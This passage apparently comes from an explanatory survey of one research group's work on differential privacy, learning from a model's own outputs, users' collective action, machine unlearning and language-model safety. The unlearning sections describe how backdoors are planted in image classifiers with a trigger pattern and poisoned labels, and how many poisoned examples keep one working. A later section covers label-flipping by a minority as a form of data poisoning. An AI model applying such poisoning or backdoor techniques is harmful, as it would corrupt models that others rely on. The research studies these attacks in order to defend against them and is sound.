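Some added noise is therefore necessary, though LoRA may need less of it. Suppose an algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the gradient and then multiplies by M. The result lies in a random r-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional space, so an observer sees only the part of any difference that falls inside that subspace. On average, this part has r/d of the difference's squared length. With d = 2,000 and r = 20, that is 1%, so the sensitivity is about a tenth as large. Some random subspaces capture much more of the difference, and Hu and colleagues account for this by adding the probability of drawing one to δ. For larger r they proved a different guarantee, with noise added after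 the multiplication, but it requires the data to satisfy alignment conditions that they admit are hard to verify.

They tested the small-r method by fine-tuning the last layer of a 50-layer image network on CIFAR-10. Under strict privacy, it was more accurate than DP-SGD, the usual private training algorithm, which adds noise to the full gradient. Under looser privacy, DP-SGD did as well or slightly better, because the noise mattered less and the restriction to r dimensions mattered more. Standard private LoRA-FA, which adds noise at a different point, showed the same pattern but beat DP-SGD only under even stricter privacy.

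Düngler and Sanyal presented a new algorithm for finding the k directions in which data vary most in *An Iterative Algorithm for Differentially Private k-PCA with Adaptive Noise*, which FoRML's *Publications* lists under NeurIPS 2025. PILLAR, from Sanyal's postdoctoral years, needed public data to find these directions. The new algorithm estimates them privately from the sensitive data, and it adapts the noise to the data instead of always adding enough for the worst case.

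### Learning from a model's own outputs

Developers increasingly train models on text and labels that earlier models produced. One audit estimated that the AI-written share of posts on Medium and Quora rose from about 2% in early 2022 to between 37% and 39% in October 2024. Over successive generations, models trained this way tend to lose the rare parts of the original data and get worse, which researchers call model collapse. Most of the theory concerns particular kinds of model or statistical estimate. Sanyal's group instead asked when this feedback makes learning impossible for any algorithm.

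Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues (2025) began with classification in *Learning in an Echo Chamber*. The paper was accepted in 2025, the year given in FoRML's list, and appeared in 2026 at SODA, a conference on algorithms. The setting is online learning, as in the earlier work on privacy, except that the labels may be wrong. In each round the learner publishes a rule, and an adversary then reveals an example with either its true label or the label that one of the learner's earlier rules would have given it. The learner isn't told which, and only errors on true labels count as mistakes.

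Suppose the examples are the numbers 1 to 1,000, and the true rule gives label 1 to every number from some unknown threshold upwards. Without replay, a learner can halve the range of possible thresholds with each mistake, so it makes at most about 10 mistakes. With replay, a learner that uses this strategy can keep making mistakes indefinitely. Suppose it first guesses a threshold of 500. The adversary reveals that 700 has label 0, which must be true because the learner has never predicted it, and the learner moves its guess to 850. The learner has now labelled 800 first as 1 and then as 0, and either label could still be correct. The adversary can then present 800 in every round with the opposite of the learner's prediction. Either label could be a replay, so the learner never finds out which is true. Because the adversary can choose the true threshold at the end, it can ensure that at least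 half of those predictions were wrong.

To avoid this problem, a learner can start by predicting 0 everywhere and change a prediction only when it sees a 1 that it has never predicted, since such a 1 must be genuine. It then lowers its threshold exactly to that number, so it never predicts a 1 that might be wrong. This method can be slow, because an adversary who reveals 1,000, then 999, then 998 forces a mistake every time. Dmitriev and colleagues proved that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. If the examples instead arrive at random from a fixed distribution, the expected number of mistakes grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

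Their main theorem extends this to every class of rules. The threshold dimension of a class is the largest k for which some k + 1 of its rules behave like thresholds on some k points, with the first rule giving no point the label 1, the second giving it only to the first point, the third only to the first two, and so on. The extended threshold dimension is the smallest threshold dimension that can be achieved by swapping the labels 0 and 1 on a chosen set of points and then adding every intersection of the resulting rules, where an intersection predicts 1 only if all of its rules do. A cautious learner like the one above makes at most that many mistakes, and every learner can be forced to make a number of the same order. For some classes, the ordinary Littlestone dimension stays constant while the extended threshold dimension grows with the number of points, so replay can make an easy problem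 arbitrarily hard.

The result is worse for "proper" learners, which must always publish a rule from the class itself. Suppose the true rule is a union of two intervals, and the learner has seen three separate points with label 1. Any two intervals that contain all three points also cover a gap where the learner doesn't know the labels, and covering it leads to mistakes that grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A learner free to publish any rule can avoid this by predicting 1 only at the three points. Dmitriev and colleagues proved that proper learning under replay is possible exactly when, after some swapping of labels, every intersection of rules in the class is itself in the class.

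*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026), accepted by ICML that year, deals with text rather than labels. It builds on a game that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. An adversary secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known collection and reveals valid strings one at a time. After each one, the generator outputs a string of its own. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs are valid and new. With replay, the adversary may also show the generator its own past outputs, including invalid ones.

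Whether replay does harm depends on the definition of success. In uniform generation, a fixed number of distinct examples must suffice for every language in the collection. In non-uniform generation, the number may depend on the language. In generation in the limit, it may also depend on the order of the examples, which must eventually include every valid string. A proper generator outputs a whole language from the collection in each round, and the adversary may then replay any string in that language. Eventually, every language the generator outputs must contain only valid strings.

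| Kind of generation | Finite collections | Countable collections | All collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | no harm | no harm | no harm |
| Non-uniform | no harm | can become impossible | can become impossible |
| In the limit | no harm | no harm | can become impossible |
| Proper, in the limit | can become impossible | can become impossible | can become impossible |

In the uniform case, the generator can repeat the first example until it has received the required number of distinct strings. These must all be valid, because its only output so far is the first example, which is known to be valid. It can then generate as usual.

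This fails when the generator doesn't know how long to wait. For example, a collection of languages made of whole numbers might contain one language with all the positive numbers and, for each n, another with 1 to n, zero and all the negative numbers. If d examples are enough for the first language, the adversary can show 1 to d and from then on show the generator its own latest output. If the language is all the positive numbers, the generator must keep producing new positive numbers. But the same stream is possible if the language contains only 1 to d and the numbers from zero down, because everything after d could be a replay. In that case every new positive number is wrong, so no generator can satisfy both requirements.

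For generation in the limit, Racca and colleagues give an algorithm that works for every countable collection. It relies only on examples it has never output. For each pair of languages not yet ruled out, it also reserves a "witness", a string that belongs to only one of them, and never outputs it. If the witness later appears among the examples, it must be genuine, so the generator can rule out the language that lacks it. For some uncountable collections, a single replayed string is enough to make every generator fail.

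Both papers support precautions that developers already take. Watermarks and records of where data came from help a developer recognise synthetic text, much as the algorithm recognises its own outputs, and filtering what a model publishes resembles reserving witnesses. But developers have a harder task, because the algorithm receives exact copies of its own outputs, whereas synthetic text on the web has often been edited or written by someone else's model. However, the adversary is more hostile than ordinary data collection, so an impossibility theorem here does not mean that a real model will collapse. The definition of success also ignores loss of variety, the symptom that worries most people. A generator still counts as successful if it stops producing anything rare and outputs an endless supply of valid but monotonous strings. Racca and colleagues suggest studying replay's effect on variety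 next, and they note that reserving witnesses may itself reduce variety.

### Collective action by users

Sanyal has also worked with Omri Ben-Dov and Samira Samadi on how users can coordinate changes to their own data to influence a platform's model. Earlier theory had mostly treated the platform's classifier as close to the best possible for its data. *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, their ICML 2024 paper with Jake Fawkes, showed that a collective's success also depends on how the platform trains its model. They studied distributionally robust optimisation, which gives extra weight to groups with high error and so can change a collective's effective size, and ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which tends to favour simple patterns.

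The three and Țifrea applied the idea to fairness in *Fairness for the People, by the People: Minority Collective Action* (2025). Members of a minority change the labels on their own data so that the model treats their group more fairly, without the company's cooperation. Suppose 100 minority members share a profile, and the training data label 40 of them suitable for a job and 60 unsuitable. An accurate classifier will reject everyone with that profile. If 11 of the 60 change their label, the majority becomes 51 to 49, and the classifier accepts all 100, even though the other 89 did nothing. However, measured against the original labels, the classifier now makes 60 errors instead of 40. Ben-Dov and colleagues proposed three ways of choosing which labels to change, and found in experiments on real datasets that part of a minority could reduce unfairness substantially with little increase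 in overall error.

This is technically data poisoning, though with a sympathetic motive. A company that filters out suspicious labels to protect itself from attackers may also silence the minority, and the two groups' labels may look the same in the data.

A company that wants to help such groups itself can use worst-group optimisation, which trains a model to improve accuracy for the group where it is lowest, instead of average accuracy. This is difficult to combine with differential privacy because, as Sanyal, Hu and Yang explained in 2022, the noise that hides one person can also hide a small group. FoRML has continued to work on this problem, and in 2026 the workshop Theory and Practice of Differential Privacy accepted a FoRML paper on private fair learning.

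## Machine unlearning and language model safety, 2022 to 2026

Unlearning methods that use less computation than retraining from scratch may leave some of the deleted data's influence in the model. For deep networks, there is usually no proof that these methods remove it, so developers have to test whether they worked. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu et al., 2022), which Sanyal co-wrote, argued that the usual tests were too easy to pass.

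### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Most researchers tested an unlearning method by deleting either a random sample of the training data or a whole class, then comparing the result with a model retrained without the deleted data. But if they delete 500 random photographs of cats, the retrained model learns much the same things from the remaining ones and classifies new cats about as well as the original did. An unlearning method that did nothing would therefore have about the same test error.

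Comparing an unlearned model's weights with those of a model retrained without the deleted data is also an unreliable test of unlearning. Goel and colleagues proved that two networks can have almost identical weights and test error but differ greatly in robustness and fairness. The test can also wrongly reject a model that contains no information about the deleted data, such as a network with random weights, because its weights are far from those of a retrained model.

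Sanyal and his colleagues designed the Interclass Confusion test to check whether an unlearning method removes the influence of mislabelled training data. The tester swaps the labels of some training images from two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and trains a network on them. The tester then applies the unlearning method to delete the mislabelled images and counts how often the network still confuses the two classes. More confusion than in a model retrained without those images is a sign that their influence remains. Errors on the deleted images show memorisation, and errors on new images show that the network has generalised from the wrong labels.

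Goel and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a 110-layer network, much as some published methods do. On the older test of deleting a whole class, this looked as good as retraining the whole network. The newer Interclass Confusion test showed that the earlier layers still held most of the information about the deleted images.

Some published methods did badly even on the easier test. On a small dataset with five classes, one method took 142 seconds, compared with 10 for retraining from scratch, and the network still assigned 94.6% of the deleted class's training images to that class. Two other methods made the network forget much of the class but left test errors of 74% and 80%, compared with 80% for random guessing. A simple baseline, which continued training the last ten layers on the remaining data, did better. It cut the share of deleted images that the network still classified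 correctly from 98.0% to 15.6% in five seconds.

The test also shows that erasing information may not be enough. If half the cats are labelled as dogs and half the dogs as cats, the original network cannot learn to tell them apart, but a model retrained on only the correctly labelled half can. An unlearning method has to match the retrained model, so it has to learn something from the remaining data. A method that claims to handle any deletion must pass the test, but passing doesn't prove that it has removed everything.

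### When some of the bad data stays hidden

In that test, the developer knows exactly which images have the wrong labels, but someone who discovers tampering in a dataset scraped from the web will probably find only some of it. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this problem from deletion for privacy, which has a different aim. A person who withdraws consent specifies which data must go, and removing good data usually lowers accuracy. Corrective unlearning starts from a sample of the corrupted data and should raise accuracy on the inputs that the corruption affected, without having to hide what the corrupted data were.

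Privacy methods try to match the result of retraining without the deleted data, but when only some of the corrupted data has been found, retraining can fail to remove its effects, and so can methods that approximate retraining. Goel and colleagues added a small white pattern to 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and gave all 500 the same label, so that the trained network would assign any image with the pattern to that class. If a developer finds 400 of these images and retrains without them, the remaining 100, or 0.2% of the data, are enough to keep the backdoor working. When fewer than 80% of the altered images were identified, retraining brought no improvement.

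With swapped labels, by contrast, retraining improved steadily as the developer identified more of the mislabelled images. This is presumably because each one that remains confuses the model a little, whereas a few poisoned images can be enough for it to learn the whole pattern.

Selective Synaptic Dampening, an existing method, removed the backdoor when the developer had identified only 10% of the poisoned images. It shrinks the weights that matter much more for the identified images than for the rest of the data. In the poisoned network, a few weights stood out sharply, and shrinking them broke the link between the pattern and the wrong label without anyone having to find the other 450 images. The method failed to correct the confusion between two classes, which was spread over many weights. It also lowered accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 images by about nine percentage points, from 90.5%.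 No method tested handled both kinds of corruption when 80% or less of the corrupted data had been identified.

These experiments make the developer's task easier in two ways. The identified images are a random sample of the corrupted ones, whereas real detection tools may find only the obvious cases, and no clean image is flagged by mistake. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* nonetheless repeats the 80% figure in a 2026 summary of the problem, and adds that existing methods fail against large-scale poisoning.

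Sanyal also worked on finding the corrupted data. FoRML lists *Delta-Influence* (2024), which is about unlearning poisons with influence functions. These functions estimate how much each training example affects a prediction. Alex, Siddiqui, Sanyal and Krueger showed in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2025) that several attackers can plant backdoors in one model at once, and that existing defences work poorly against such attacks. Their defence detects poisoned examples from how the loss on them changes during training. It cut the attackers' average success rate on CIFAR-10 to 8%, compared with an average of 63% for other defences.

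### Deletion with a proof

Certified unlearning requires a proof, rather than a test, that the method produces a model whose distribution is nearly the same as that of a model retrained without the deleted data. The difference is measured by ε and δ, as in differential privacy. Most such proofs assume that training has finished. *Online Learning and Unlearning* (Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal, 2025) studies a model that keeps learning while deletion requests arrive. After each request, all later outputs must look as though the model had never seen the deleted example.

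Their simpler method relies on gradient descent pulling together two models that differ only in whether they took one step on the deleted example. If the losses are smooth and curve upwards strongly enough, every later step on shared data shrinks the distance between the models by some factor γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, 50 steps reduce it to about 0.5% of its original size, so a little noise hides the rest. If the losses are merely convex, the distance may not shrink, and deleting an early example can require much more noise.

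Wei, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Provable unlearning in topic modeling and downstream tasks*, proved unlearning guarantees for models that a developer first trains on general text and then adapts to a task. They studied topic models, simple language models that ignore word order and treat each document as a mixture of topics. Adapting the model to a task increases the number of documents a developer can delete before the model gets noticeably worse by a factor of about qr, where r is the number of topics and q is the share of the rarest topic that the task uses. With 100 topics and a rarest relevant share of 5%, the developer can delete about five times as many documents, constants aside. The original model needn't change, but the advantage disappears if users can obtain it separately from the adapted model. Topic models can't generate text one word after another, so the result is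 only a first step towards guarantees for modern language models.

Both papers add noise, and noise costs accuracy. In *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026), Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal showed that many certified methods add more than they need, because they borrow their noise level from differential privacy. Let f be the quantity that the method computes before adding noise, and let m be the largest number of records that someone may delete. The borrowed level depends on the global sensitivity,

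GS = the maximum of ‖f(S) − f(S′)‖ over all datasets S and S′ that differ in at most m records.

Heinzler and colleagues replaced it with the retain sensitivity, which depends on the data R that remain after the deletion:

RS(R) = the maximum of ‖f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)‖ over all sets Z of at most m records.

Differential privacy has to hide the difference between any two neighbouring datasets, including the worst pair imaginable. Unlearning has to hide only what someone removed from R. The remaining records are the same whether the developer unlearns or retrains, so both can use the same noise level. Heinzler and colleagues proved that Gaussian noise with standard deviation

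σ = (RS(R)/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

is enough for ε and δ below 1. Differential privacy doesn't allow this shortcut. Neighbouring datasets could call for different amounts of noise, and the amount itself could then reveal which dataset the algorithm used. Nor may the noise depend on the record that someone actually deleted, since a retrained model would know nothing about it. That is why the definition takes the maximum over every possible Z.

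A hypothetical company publishes its median salary, and all salaries are between 0 and 1 million kroner. One of its 1,002 employees asks for their salary to be deleted. The median of the remaining 1,001 salaries is 400,000, and its neighbours are 399,800 and 400,300. The original median was the average of the middle two salaries, so it was between 399,900 and 400,150 whatever the deleted salary was. The deletion therefore changed the median by at most 150 kroner, which is the retain sensitivity. The global sensitivity is 500,000 kroner, because in another company the middle salary could be 0 and the next one 1 million.

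With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the formula multiplies the sensitivity by about 9.7. The retain sensitivity gives noise with a standard deviation of about 1,450 kroner, which leaves the median useful. The global sensitivity gives a standard deviation of about 4.8 million kroner, nearly five times the highest possible salary.

A median is quick to recompute and so doesn't need unlearning, but the same reasoning applies to models such as logistic regression, which are trained by minimising a loss function. The more steeply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, the less one record can move that minimum. Standard methods assume the flattest curve that any dataset could produce, which depends only on a setting called the regularisation strength, λ. Heinzler and colleagues instead used the curvature of the loss on the remaining data, λ_R. This makes their bound on the sensitivity smaller by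 a factor of λ_R/λ, or (λ_R/λ)³ for a widely used method that makes one corrective step before adding noise. If λ_R is ten times λ, the noise falls tenfold, or a thousandfold for the method with the corrective step.

On handwritten digits reduced to between 15 and 50 dimensions, the standard noise left the classifier close to random guessing at small values of λ, which developers often prefer because they give the best accuracy. The reduced noise brought it close to the accuracy of retraining. The gain depends on the data. For the total weight of a minimum spanning tree, the lowest-weight set of links that connects a network, the two sensitivities differed by orders of magnitude on a migration network and hardly at all on a Bitcoin network.

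The method needs the whole remaining dataset at the time of deletion, and Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to compute the sensitivity efficiently. This matters because a developer with all the data and enough computing power could retrain instead. The certificate also doesn't protect the people whose data remains. In the salary example, anyone who learns the noise level can work out the difference between two colleagues' salaries.

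The result also improves the unlearning guarantee for models that are already differentially private. If such a model has ε = 1 and the retain sensitivity is at most 1% of the global sensitivity, the unchanged model satisfies unlearning with ε = 0.1 after ten people's records are deleted. The usual calculation would give ε = 10.

### How safety training changes a language model

Developers of language models also use "unlearning" more loosely, to mean training that makes unwanted answers less likely. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) compared this kind of unlearning with two other ways of teaching a model to refuse unsafe requests. One trains the model on examples of good responses, and the other, direct preference optimisation, trains it on pairs of better and worse ones.

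Whether a request is unsafe often depends on a combination of words. Asking how to design a bomb is unsafe, but asking how to design a bicycle or about the history of bombs is not. Jain and colleagues built an artificial language in which they controlled which combinations counted as unsafe. They trained small networks on it and checked several of the findings on Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

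Before safety training, the networks represented safe and unsafe requests similarly. Afterwards, the two formed separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers. Unlearning and preference optimisation separated them more than training on good responses alone. The weights changed little, and in the layers that Jain and colleagues examined, the change had almost no effect on safe requests and acted mainly on unsafe ones. The networks' output also became less sensitive to small changes in unsafe requests and more sensitive to small changes in safe ones.

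They then scaled the change in the weights up and down. A larger change strengthened refusals without harming performance on safe requests, which supports the view that the change itself causes the refusals. The result also suggests that safety training mostly adds a reaction to requests the network recognises as unsafe. The knowledge from earlier training seems to remain, even when the training objective is called unlearning.

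### Steering a model with private examples

Developers can also change a language model's behaviour without training it. In a method called steering, they collect pairs of good and bad answers to the same questions, run them through the model, and average the differences between its internal activations. They later add this average to the model's activations to push it towards the good behaviour. But if the examples come from patients' records, the steered model may reveal those examples.

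Anmol Goel (Technical University of Darmstadt), Yaxi Hu, Iryna Gurevych and Sanyal made the procedure private in *Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025). Their method limits the length of each difference, so that no single example can move the average far, and then adds Gaussian noise to the average. The developer adds the noise only once, and the model can then answer any number of questions with no further loss of privacy.

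With 1,000 examples, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 gave ε = 0.4 for each layer, for a total of ε = 2 across the five steered layers. For the smallest dataset, with 290 examples, the same noise gave a much weaker guarantee of ε = 6.6.

They tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and refusal, on Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen-2.5 models with 7 billion parameters and a Gemma-2 model with 2 billion. On multiple-choice questions, private steering did about as well as ordinary steering, and it consistently beat no steering on every model except Gemma. Private steering reduced general knowledge only slightly. On a standard test, Llama-2 scored 63.6% without steering and between 58.3% and 64.9% with private steering. The lowest private score was only 1.2 points below ordinary steering.

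The results for free text, where GPT-4 graded Llama-2's answers out of ten, are less convincing. For sycophancy, hallucination and refusal, ordinary steering raised the score by only 0.12, and private steering by 0.02. The texts were of similar quality partly because steering had changed so little. On two other behaviours, private steering scored higher than ordinary steering, and on survival instinct it scored lower than no steering.

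To measure leakage, Goel and colleagues planted invented words in the examples and had an attacker guess from the model's answers which words they had used. On Qwen, the attacker missed 0.5% of the planted words under ordinary steering and 50% under private steering. They estimated the private version's leakage at an ε of 1.6, within the guaranteed limit of 2. Such an attack gives only a lower bound on leakage, so the proof remains the stronger evidence. The guarantee covers only the steering examples, and a model can still reveal what it memorised during its original training.

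### Can unlearning remove dangerous knowledge?

Some researchers hope to use unlearning to make models forget how to carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. In January 2025, Barez, Fu and colleagues argued in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that unlearning cannot be a complete solution. dblp lists 19 authors for the paper, with Fazl Barez first and Sanyal, Torr and Prabhu among the others.

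Their central argument concerns dual-use knowledge, which serves both good and harmful ends. Knowing how a disease spreads helps people plan both vaccinations and attacks, so a model that forgets it becomes less useful to doctors. Removing only the plainly harmful facts may not work either, because a model can combine harmless facts for a harmful purpose. There is also no exact list of what to delete for a dangerous ability, as there is when someone asks for twenty photographs to be removed.

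Barez and colleagues also warn that unlearning can interfere with a model's other safety mechanisms, and that researchers lack good ways to check whether it has worked and whether it will last. They still find it promising for privacy and for removing particular data. For safety, they would use it as one part of a broader framework and look for alternatives where it falls short.

In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) reject retraining as the goal of unlearning. They argue that people care about what a model does, so developers should provide guarantees about its outputs, such as a limit on how often it reveals private information. They give three reasons. Two models with similar weights can behave differently, as Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2022. A company can forge a training record that appears to leave out someone's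 data. A retrained model may also still produce the unwanted content, since generative models have reproduced copyrighted material without explicit training on it.

The first reason is weaker against certified unlearning than they suggest. If the unlearned and retrained models have nearly the same distribution, every kind of behaviour is nearly as likely in one as in the other, so a certificate like that of Heinzler and colleagues does constrain outputs. The third reason is much harder to answer, because even a perfect certificate only guarantees a model as good as the retrained one, which may not be good enough when the knowledge is dangerous.

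Conformal prediction, the main technique that Alkhatib and colleagues recommend for guarantees on outputs, assumes that future inputs will resemble those the developer used to calibrate it. That is reasonable for ordinary users, but someone trying to extract dangerous information will deliberately choose unusual requests. Such a guarantee also would not satisfy a person who wants their data removed from the model altogether.
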